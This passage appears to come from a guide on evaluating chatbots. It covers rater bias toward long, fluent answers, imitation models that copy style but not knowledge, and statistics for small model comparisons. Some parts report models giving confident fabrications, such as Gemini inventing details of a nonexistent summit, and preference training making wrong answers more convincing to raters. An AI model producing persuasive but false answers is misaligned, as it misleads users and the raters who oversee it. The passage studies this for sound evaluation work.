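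A win counts as 1 and a tie as half. The expected score is 50% with no lead and 64% with a lead of 100 points.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major factual errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which gives the wrong answer an expected score of 58%. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, which gives the right answer an expected score of 69%.

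Between two long answers, the crowdworkers preferred the correct one to the one with major errors by 66 points (59%). But they preferred a long correct answer to a short correct one by 121 points (67%), so halving an answer's length lowered its score nearly twice as much as filling it with major errors. Among the experts, major errors lowered the score by 270 points and halving the length lowered it by 133.

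It is reasonable to prefer a longer answer if it contains more useful detail, as the experts also did. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers rated longer answers higher until the text became repetitive. But false details make an answer look just as thorough as true ones do.

In a second round, Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Even on accuracy, crowdworkers still rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, by 1030 to 963, while experts preferred the correct ones by 1040 to 963. Crowdworkers judged all three qualities on the same form, so their impression of one may have influenced their ratings of the others (the halo effect). They may also not have known or checked what was true.

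The experts' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. The twelve kinds of answer can be paired in 66 ways, so 200 comparisons give only about three per pairing. The two groups' choices also agreed hardly more often than chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and Aji used two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude-1, as judges. Both ranked long answers with bad grammar below long answers with major factual errors.

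Deliberate errors such as Floga are also easier to spot than most of the errors a model makes by itself, so the experiment probably overstates how well raters catch errors.

### A fine-tuned copy that sounded better

In 2023, raters' bias toward style misled model developers. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy it at low cost, and many reported that they had nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, estimated that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

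Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built similar copies and were at first impressed themselves. When 71 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without being told which was which, they judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues then tested the models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers. The larger of their two LLaMA models scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's answers and 15 afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31.

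The training changed the model's style much more than its knowledge. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy did 81% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an introduction, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct, but the copy's is wrong throughout.

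The crowdworkers had good reason to like the copies. The original models often failed to do what the prompt asked, while the copies stayed on task and gave more relevant, fluent answers. Some of the fall in measured factual accuracy may also come from format, because Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, and a model trained on long conversations may give a correct answer in the wrong form. But even if the copies' true accuracy had not fallen, raters would still have judged them nearly equal to ChatGPT despite a large gap in factual knowledge.

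Developers who compare a fine-tuned copy with the original also can't tell from higher star ratings whether the copy is more accurate or only sounds more accurate. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same original model on short factual questions instead, its score rose from 20 to 27.

### Do experts catch the errors?

Gudibande and colleagues suggest using experts as raters, and the results from Wu and Aji support this. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) used highly expert raters, ten NASA scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system twelve questions about them.

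In the first part of a two-hour session, the participants read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them. In the second part, they went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about possible errors, which the researchers had drawn up from an earlier study of 68 answers.

| Kind of error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | More experts who noticed it with the list |
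|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details (authors, dates, titles and so on) | 1 | 8 |

All ten noticed that the system had misunderstood their work. But only one noticed invented citation details without the list, and that seems to have been luck, because the expert's own name was wrong. (The paper's table credits the list with eight more experts, although its text names only five.)

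The experts also distinguished accuracy from relevance better than the crowdworkers in the swapped-answer test did. One expert asked how a type of optical component is made and got a description of its properties. The expert said that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked". Most of the experts also liked the system to state that it couldn't answer, so at least some raters don't mark a system down for not answering.

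Nobody remembers the page numbers and digital identifiers of every paper they cite, even in their own field. If an answer cites page 13 of a ten-page article, an expert has to open the article to see that the page doesn't exist. Many small facts have to be looked up in the same way. A historian will notice if an answer confuses two wars, but may well miss a wrong date for a minor treaty.

The effect of the list is uncertain because the experts always used it on their second reading, when they might have found some of the errors without it. They also found the list tiring to use. The system relied on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that is now old, and current models may invent fewer citations. Still, the study shows that even raters with deep knowledge of a subject may not check the details.

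Planted errors give a clearer idea of how often experts miss mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained deliberate errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% when the assessment was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's output was wrong. Judging an assessment of a video is a different task from judging an answer about history, so the exact percentages don't carry over.

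*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites similar figures for medical trainees, who detected false AI output with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex clinical cases.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence concerns old models, because Hosking and colleagues, Wu and Aji, and Gudibande and colleagues collected ratings of answers by models from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer errors on ordinary questions, so we can learn little about them from a figure such as 24.6%. But more recent work suggests that their wrong answers are harder to spot.

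In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three researchers evaluate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. The researchers didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. In the first two rounds, they rated the answers on five-point scales. In the third, they looked for errors directly, and some of the questions were about things that don't exist.

One of these questions was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels. Gemini described the event and its outcomes, citing credible references that were unrelated to any such summit. Another was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and none of the evaluators reported this as a problem.

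In the rounds with five-point scales, the evaluators often mixed up the qualities they were rating. Some lowered the score for correctness because an answer lacked depth. One complained that an answer named only one public health problem at the Olympic Games, although the question had asked for one. The evaluators tended to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers with more references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. They also disagreed widely. When a chatbot failed to give a train timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another a middling score and the third the highest.

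The study had three evaluators, so it can't show how common any of this is, and Oliveira and colleagues present it mainly as a description of how people judge. But the evaluators were researchers in communication and technology who knew they were taking part in a study of AI errors, so an ordinary user would probably be less careful.

Raters may miss errors partly because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines confident answers from a language model that runs on Apple devices. A program that used only features a user can see scored 0.55 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer, it would pick out the wrong one about 55% of the time. Answer length didn't help on factual questions (0.51), and neither did the model's stated confidence, which averaged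 about 99%. If right and wrong answers have the same style, even attentive raters have to know the facts or look them up to find the errors.

Seeing a model's reasoning did not noticeably help students judge whether its answers were right in one small study. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had 19 students each judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, eight shown alone and eight shown with the model's reasoning. The students judged 83.6% correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that the reasoning made their judgements worse.

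For the rest of the study, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, after checking that these agreed moderately well with the students. They measured how well explanations help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. An overall percentage would be misleading, because a rater who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. They therefore divided the answers into four groups:

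- right answers that a rater had accepted without the explanation
- right answers that a rater had rejected without it
- wrong answers that a rater had rejected without it
- wrong answers that a rater had accepted without it

The score is the share of verdicts that are correct after the rater sees the explanation, calculated for each group and then averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5.

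Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, including Grok-4, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mostly because of their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, whose answers anyone would struggle to judge. The division into groups controls for difficulty only roughly.

Comparing one model at different stages of training is more informative. With the open model Tulu 3.1, raters correctly rejected 72% of the wrong answers in the last group after the first stage of fine-tuning, but only 60% after further training on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preference training made explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Hosking and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2023, when they found that answers from Llama 2, which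 had also been trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than equally well-rated answers from another model. They called that evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways. If they are right, star ratings and preference training share a weakness, because raters reward answers that seem right and developers then train models to produce more of them.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make errors easier to spot by rewriting the explanations. On factual questions, neither simpler language nor a clearer structure consistently helped. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models they tried.

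## How large a difference can ten questions detect?

In the invented comparison, A leads by half a star and B leads by two right answers. For either lead, we can estimate how far the result on ten questions is likely to be from the result on a very large number of similar questions.

### Half a star

Both variants answered the same questions, so the tester can subtract B's rating from A's on each one. This *paired comparison* removes the effect of whatever makes a question easy or hard for both variants. The ten differences are 1, 0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. A was rated higher on six questions, lower on one and the same on three, and the average difference is 0.5 stars.

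A *confidence interval* puts a range around this average. The method behind a 95% interval should, over many repetitions of the whole comparison, produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. The usual formula is:

average difference ± multiplier × (standard deviation ÷ √number of questions)

The standard deviation of the ten differences is 0.71. Dividing it by √10 gives the *standard error*, 0.22, which is roughly how far an average of ten such differences typically falls from the true average. The normal approximation multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.94 stars. The t method for ten questions multiplies it by 2.26 and gives −0.01 to 1.01 stars.

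The *sign test* counts wins, regardless of their size. It excludes the three ties, so A has six wins in seven decisive questions. If the variants were equally good, each decisive question would be like the toss of a fair coin. Seven tosses can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. In eight of them A wins at least six times, and in another eight B does. The p-value is therefore 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125.

| Method | Result | Excludes a true difference of zero? |
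|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 0.06 to 0.94 stars | yes |
| t interval | −0.01 to 1.01 stars | no, but only just |
| Exact sign test | p = 0.125 | no |

Researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 0.05 or, equivalently for many methods, if the 95% interval excludes zero. A tester could therefore call A's lead significant or not, depending on which method their spreadsheet includes.

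### Why the methods disagree

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve however the observations themselves are distributed, but ten observations are not many. The formula also treats the standard deviation of 0.71 as exact, although it is estimated from the same ten questions. If A had received four stars instead of five on question 10, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.83, which includes zero, and the difference would no longer be significant.

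The t method uses a larger multiplier because ten observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The method would be exact if the differences followed a bell curve, but here they take only three values.

The sign test needs neither assumption. It also doesn't assume equal steps between stars, since it uses only the order of two ratings. But it has very few possible results. With seven decisive questions, the p-value can only be 0.016, 0.125, 0.453 or 1, so only a 7–0 win is significant. Two equal variants would produce such a win 1.6% of the time, which makes the test stricter than the usual 5% threshold. Some statisticians soften this by counting only half the probability of the observed result, which gives a "mid-p" value of 0.07 for a 6–1 win.

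The Wilcoxon signed-rank test normally gives more weight to larger differences. All seven decisive differences here are one star, so they get equal weight, and the exact p-value is also 0.125. But some programs switch to a normal approximation when differences are tied, and would report about 0.06. An exact *permutation test* avoids the approximation by going through every way of swapping the two ratings on each question and counting how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that does this for comparisons of up to twelve questions. For A and B, the permutation test also gives a p-value of 0.125.

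For ten ratings from one to five, the exact tests are the most trustworthy because they don't need a large sample or depend on an estimated standard deviation. The choice of test matters less with more questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many small comparisons of up to 100 items. When the variants were equal on a five-point scale, the paired t-test wrongly found a difference 4.7% of the time, the Wilcoxon test 4.1% and the sign test 2.5%. When there was a real difference, the t-test found it 49% of the time and the sign test 41%. Because the sign test misses more real differences, someone with 50 questions could reasonably prefer one of the other two.

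A p-value of 0.125 doesn't show that the variants are equal, because the t interval includes both no lead and a full-star lead for A. The interval also applies only to new questions rated by the same person. Someone else might prefer B's style on every question, and we couldn't tell that from one person's ratings.

### Two more right answers

The fact-check found six right answers out of ten for A and eight for B. For a share such as 8 out of 10, the normal interval is:

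*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. For B, the formula gives a range of 55% to 105%, but the share can't exceed 100%. For a variant with ten right answers out of ten, it gives 100% to 100%, even though ten questions can't prove that the variant never makes a mistake.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. With *z* = 1.96, it is:

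[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± (*z* ÷ 2*n*) × √(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

The formula centres each interval on the share of correct answers the variant would have if it had answered nearly four more questions and got half of them right. This moves the centre from 60% to 57% for A and from 80% to 72% for B. The intervals are 31% to 83% for A and 49% to 94% for B. On this evidence, B could get half its answers wrong or rarely make a mistake.

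Each of the two intervals describes one variant alone, so the heavy overlap between them doesn't show whether B is better. The paired comparison uses only the questions on which the variants disagree.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 5 | 1 |
| **A wrong** | 3 | 1 |

The five questions that both models got right and the one that both got wrong don't show which model is more accurate. Of the other four, only B got three right. The exact version of *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, is a sign test on these four. A fair coin tossed four times gives a split at least as uneven as 3–1, in either direction, in ten of the sixteen possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.625.

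An interval for the difference is more informative. The Bonett–Price method adds one question to the count for each of the two kinds of disagreement, then uses a normal approximation. The resulting interval runs from B being 22 percentage points less accurate than A to B being 56 points more accurate.

### The probability that B is better

Most people who compare two variants want to know the probability that B is really more accurate. A p-value doesn't measure that, because it is calculated on the assumption that the variants are equally accurate.

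A *Bayesian* calculation can give a direct answer, but only by assuming something about the variants beforehand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, suggest starting from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After the test, the possible accuracies follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1:

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

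This gives Beta(7, 5) for A and Beta(9, 3) for B. A program draws a random accuracy for each variant from its curve and repeats this a few thousand times. B's accuracy is higher in 82% of the draws.

The 82% probability and the p-value of 0.625 come from the same data, and both are correct. The evidence weakly favours B, so B is more likely to be the better model, but A could still be equally good or better. The calculation that gives the 82% probability also gives a 95% range for the difference, from roughly 20 points in A's favour to 50 points in B's.

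The figure of 0.82 also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If all accuracies are equally likely for each variant separately, then a gap of 40 points between them is quite plausible before the test begins. That is a strange thing to believe about a model and its compressed copy. Suppose instead that the tester expects the two to differ by only a few points, with a standard deviation of five points around zero. The same ten questions then give a probability of only about 0.60 that B is better. (The simple calculation also ignores the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues provide a more elaborate version that takes it into account.)

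### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated results, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

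With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. For ten questions, an exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 77%. Most of the shortfall comes from variants that got every question right or every question wrong, because their intervals have zero width and so always miss the true accuracy.

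The *bootstrap* also failed. This popular method draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their average varies. If all ten answers are correct, every new sample contains only correct answers, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every sample size. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which many statistics programs offer, was too wide and contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

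The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues made all true accuracies equally likely, as the method assumes. They therefore repeated the simulation with accuracies bunched around the middle or near either end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide when there were few questions, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

These failures also occur in real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for published results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. In both, some normal intervals shrank to a single point and others extended beyond the possible range of scores.

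Arawjo's newer simulations support the same choice for a single variant. With 15 questions and a wide range of true accuracies, many of them extreme, normal intervals contained the true value 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. On small samples from real benchmarks, the figures were 85% and 96%. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons of right and wrong answers. In the worst case, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true value 92% of the time, compared with 89% for Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. With ten questions, this disagreement matters little in practice because both methods give very wide intervals.

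The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is partly a judgement call, and exact tests remain valid below it, but it is a sensible warning that a small sample can show little.

### Results that ten questions can't give

With five questions, the sign test cannot reach significance. Even if A wins all five, the p-value is 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625. The test needs at least six decisive questions, and with exactly six, one variant has to win them all.

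| Decisive questions | Narrowest significant win | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 |

Ties make a difference harder to detect, and right-or-wrong marks produce many ties because two good variants both get most questions right. With ten questions, the exact paired test can find a significant difference only if one variant gets at least six more right than the other, such as nine against three. Six right answers for A and eight for B could not have been significant, whichever questions each got right.

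The ranking itself is also unreliable. Suppose that one variant really gets 80% of such questions right and another 70%, and that their errors are independent. On ten questions, the better variant scores higher 60% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the worse variant scores higher 22% of the time. In practice, variants tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the worse variant less likely to come out ahead. With independent errors, exactly one variant is right on 38% of questions. If that share is only 20%, the worse variant scores higher about 12% of the time, but ties rise to 24%.

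A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. A variant that makes an error on 26% of questions still has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ = 0.05

Ten right answers out of ten therefore rule out error rates above 26% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. To rule out an error rate above 1%, a variant would need 299 right answers in a row. This matters when errors can do serious harm, as in medical or financial advice, where one wrong answer in ten would be unacceptable.

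### Statistical power

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. It depends on the size of the difference, the spread of the results, the number of questions and the test used. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. A test with 80% power misses one in five real differences of that size.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people has over 80% power to detect the preference, but a sample of 25 has only about 30%. By the same arithmetic, if the better variant wins 65% of decisive questions, a test with ten decisive questions will detect the difference 9% of the time.

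| Share of decisive questions that the better variant wins | Power with ten decisive questions |
|---|---|
| 65% | 9% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

For right-or-wrong marks, a standard approximation gives the number of questions that each variant needs for 80% power:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the true accuracies, and 7.85 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% power target. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

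| True accuracies | Questions per variant, without pairing |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 85% and 90% | about 680 |

Pairing can reduce these numbers. If variants with accuracies of 80% and 90% disagree on only 14% of questions, about 110 questions are enough instead of 200. If their errors are independent, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

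Star ratings need fewer questions, at least on paper. For a paired comparison of stars, the approximation is:

*n* = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ true difference)²

If the standard deviation is 0.71, as in the invented comparison, detecting a true difference of half a star takes about 16 questions, or 18 after allowing for the t method. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a star takes about 63. These figures apply to a single rater's preferences.

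### Three raters and a hundred items

To study how researchers use such ratings, Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference on language technology. Each comparison used a rating scale to judge a new model against the best existing one. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common number of ratings per item was three, but a third of the experiments didn't report this number.

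Card and colleagues estimated how much ratings vary between items and between raters in several large datasets. They then simulated thousands of experiments with that much variation to find out what differences such studies can detect. At the level of variation typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power to detect a true difference smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 stars on a scale from one to five. Even with less variable ratings, detecting a difference of 0.2 stars on 100 items took ten or more raters per item.

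So a study with ten times as many questions and three times as many raters could easily miss a half-star difference like the one between A and B. The estimate of 18 questions was lower because it concerned only one rater's opinion. Card and colleagues treated the raters as a sample too, and allowed them to differ in how generous they are and which model they favour. If people disagree about which variant is better, asking three of them about more questions mainly measures those three people's tastes more precisely.

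The datasets came from tasks such as story writing and translation. Ratings of short factual answers could vary less, so the exact threshold of 0.8 stars may not apply, but more raters are still needed.

### Why small studies exaggerate

With low power, testers can miss real differences and tend to overestimate the ones they find. When there are few questions, only an unusually large gap counts as significant, so a significant gap is usually larger than the true one.

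The variant in the example wins 65% of decisive questions, but a significant result on ten questions requires at least nine wins. A tester who gets a significant result will therefore report a win rate of 90% or 100%. That is a lead of at least 40 percentage points over an even split, nearly three times the true lead of 15. Right-or-wrong marks need a gap of six questions out of ten, so every significant result shows a difference of at least 60 points. If the true difference is 20 points, the test will either miss it or overstate it at least threefold.

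Larger tests have the same problem when the differences are small. Card and colleagues give the example of a 500-question test on which two models agree 90% of the time. The new model alone is right on 6% of questions and the old model alone on 4%, so the new one is two points better. The test's power, or its chance of detecting that difference, is about 25%. When the measured difference is statistically significant, it averages nearly twice the true difference. With 2,000 questions, power rises to almost 80% and the exaggeration falls to about 10%.

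The worse variant can even score significantly higher than the better one. This is rare when power is high but becomes more likely as the true difference shrinks, because either variant is then almost equally likely to come out ahead by chance.

Selective reporting makes the exaggeration worse. If ten developers each try a slightly different fine-tuned copy and only the one with a striking result writes about it, readers see only the exaggerated figure. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in their survey. Smaller studies had more varied results, but their tendency to report larger improvements was too weak to distinguish from chance.

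Adding questions until the result is significant also produces false wins. A tester who checks the p-value after every question and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has many chances of a false win instead of one. Card and colleagues point out that someone who keeps going long enough can always get a significant result this way. Fixing the number of questions beforehand prevents this.

### Ranking several variants

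Comparing more variants makes it easier to find a winner by chance. Suppose six identical variants each receive ten independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.9 stars. The standard error of each average is 0.9 ÷ √10 = 0.28. For six values from the same bell curve, the average distance between the highest and the lowest is 2.53 standard deviations, so the gap between the top and bottom variants will be:

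2.53 × 0.28 = 0.7 stars

| Number of identical variants | Average gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 stars |
| 3 | 0.5 stars |
| 6 | 0.7 stars |
| 10 | 0.9 stars |
| 20 | 1.1 stars |

If six copies of the same chatbot were each rated on ten questions, their average ratings would spread out about as much as a table running from 4.3 down to 3.6, so a table like that is not clear evidence of a ranking. The gap between the highest and lowest averages will be smaller if all six answer the same questions and some questions are harder for all of them, because their averages then rise and fall together.

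Testing every pair of variants still produces false differences too often. Six variants form 15 pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of finding a false difference, six equal variants will produce at least one more than a third of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 15 pairs, the p-value has to be below 0.0033, and on ten questions only a 10–0 win meets that threshold. With eight variants there are 28 pairs, and even a 10–0 win is not enough.

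Small gaps can remain uncertain even with thousands of questions. Chandrahas re-analysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. The analysis corrected for all 36 pairs with a less severe method, Holm's, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three gaps would have had a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 if tested alone, so they became doubtful because of the number of comparisons.

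That analysis probably understates how many of the gaps are real, because Chandrahas had only each model's total score and couldn't run a paired test, which compares models question by question and is more sensitive. Still, if 14,042 questions leave the order of some neighbouring models uncertain, a ranking of six chatbots on ten questions can't support a claim about third and fourth place. Reporting groups of variants that the test couldn't separate, as Arawjo's software does, is more honest.

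### When ten questions are enough

A large difference is noticeable without statistics, even in a small comparison. If one variant gets the better rating on all ten questions, the p-value is 2 ÷ 1,024 = 0.002, which remains significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. If one variant is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, the worse one will get more of the ten questions right less than 1% of the time. An afternoon of testing will reveal a compressed copy that has lost half its knowledge, or a system prompt that makes the model refuse ordinary questions.

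A small test can also improve a decision without settling it. Someone who has to choose between variants with accuracies of 80% and 70%, and who tosses a coin after a tie, will pick the better one 69% of the time after ten questions, compared with 50% without a test. When the variants are close, a wrong choice also matters less. This argument supports using a small test to choose a tool that is easy to replace, but not to publish a ranking, because readers will take the order as a finding.

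Based on the fact-check, B is the better choice for a tester who has to choose now and cares most about accuracy. The odds that B is more accurate are about 4.6 to 1 if large gaps were plausible beforehand, and about 3 to 2 if the tester expected the variants to be close.

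## Would other questions, or a second run, give the same ranking?

In the invented comparison, A got 44 stars on the ten questions and B got 39. No statistics are needed to say that A scored higher on those ten. But someone choosing a variant usually wants to know whether A is better on questions of this kind, including ones nobody has asked yet. The ten questions can support that claim only if they are a fair sample of the questions that matter.

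*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The intervals and p-values for ten questions depend on the same assumption, although hardly any testers choose their questions at random.

### What one question can change

A got more stars than B on six questions and fewer on one, which gave a p-value of 0.125 in the sign test. If the tester had left out question 4, B's only win, A would have won all six decisive questions, and the p-value would have been 2 ÷ 64 = 0.031, which counts as significant. If the tester had left out one of A's wins instead, the score would have been 5–1 and the p-value 0.22.

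The fact-check is just as sensitive to question 4, because it is the only question that A alone got right. Without it, B leads by eight right answers to five, and the p-value falls from 0.625 to 0.25. Dropping question 4 therefore strengthens both the evidence that the rater prefers A and the evidence that B is more accurate.

A tester who has seen the results could easily find a reason to drop question 4, perhaps that it was ambiguous or too obscure. The reason might be a good one, but the p-value no longer means much if the tester looked for faults only in the question that spoiled the result.

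### How the tester chose the questions

Suppose A is right on 90% of science questions and 50% of history questions, while B is right on 70% of both. On an even mix they are equally accurate. A tester who knows more science might write eight science questions and two history questions, on which A would average 8.2 right answers and B would average 7. With a hundred questions in the same proportions, A's lead would look much more certain, but it would still come from the tester's choice of topics, which a confidence interval doesn't account for.

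If users ask four science questions for every history question, the mix is fair and A is the better choice. The tester therefore has to decide which questions the result should represent. Which? reasonably took its personal finance questions from search trends, since these reflect what people look up.

People often start looking for a new chatbot because the old one has made annoying mistakes, and the questions it got wrong are the first that come to mind for a test. A test made from them is unfair to the old chatbot because the tester has no similar list of questions that the new one got wrong.

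Developers have a similar problem when they test a variant on the questions that guided its development. A developer might try twenty system prompts on the same ten questions and keep the best. Even if every prompt has a 70% chance of producing a right answer on every question, the best of the twenty will score nine or ten out of ten about 96% of the time. On ten new questions, it will average about seven. Comparing it with another variant on the original ten questions would therefore give it an unearned lead of two or three right answers.

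### Variation between questions, runs and raters

Even if the questions are a fair sample, A's average lead over B depends partly on chance. Other questions, other runs or another rater would have given a different figure. If every rater rates every answer, the standard error of the lead is roughly:

standard error² = question variance ÷ *n* + run variance ÷ (*n* × *k*) + rater variance ÷ *m*

Here *n* is the number of questions, *k* the number of runs per question and *m* the number of raters. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. All three variances are variances of the difference between A's and B's star ratings.

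- Question variance is how much A's typical lead differs from one question to another.
- Run variance is how much the lead on one question changes when both variants answer it again.
- Rater variance is how much raters differ in their overall preference for A or B. (A rater's severity cancels out.)

The terms for questions and runs come from Miller. The rater term follows the same logic but is simplified, since it leaves out any dislike a particular rater has for a particular answer.

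The last term can be omitted if the tester cares about only one rater's opinion. If the question variance is 0.36 and the run variance is 0.25, ten questions with one run each give a standard error of √(0.036 + 0.025) ≈ 0.25 stars.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to rate per variant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 stars |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 stars |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.14 stars |
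| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.11 stars |

Asking thirty questions once requires fewer ratings than asking ten questions five times (30 rather than 50) and gives a more precise result. Repeating the same questions reduces only the run term, so ten questions would leave a standard error of 0.19 even with unlimited runs. Adding questions reduces both the question term and the run term, because each new question comes with a new run.

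Repeated runs help more when a variant's answers vary a lot from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The run variance is twice the question variance. Running every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In a similar example with two models and 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

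Sometimes a tester cares only about these ten questions, as when a help desk always gets the same ten. Variance between questions then no longer adds to the standard error either. The standard error is 0.16 stars with one run and 0.07 with five, so this tester benefits from repeated runs.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how often A would lead again with the same rater. If every possible true lead was equally plausible before the test, A would lead about 99% of the time on another run of the same questions and about 92% of the time on ten new ones. Both percentages should be lower for a tester who expected the variants to be close. B led by two right answers, but by the same method it would lead again on that measure only about 76% of the time on ten new questions, counting a tie as half.

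In a real comparison, the tester doesn't know the two variances. The differences between A's and B's stars in the invented table have a variance of 0.50, which combines variation between questions with variation between runs. To separate them, the tester has to run at least some of the questions twice.

### Why not make the model less random?

Developers can often reduce the variation between runs by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature.

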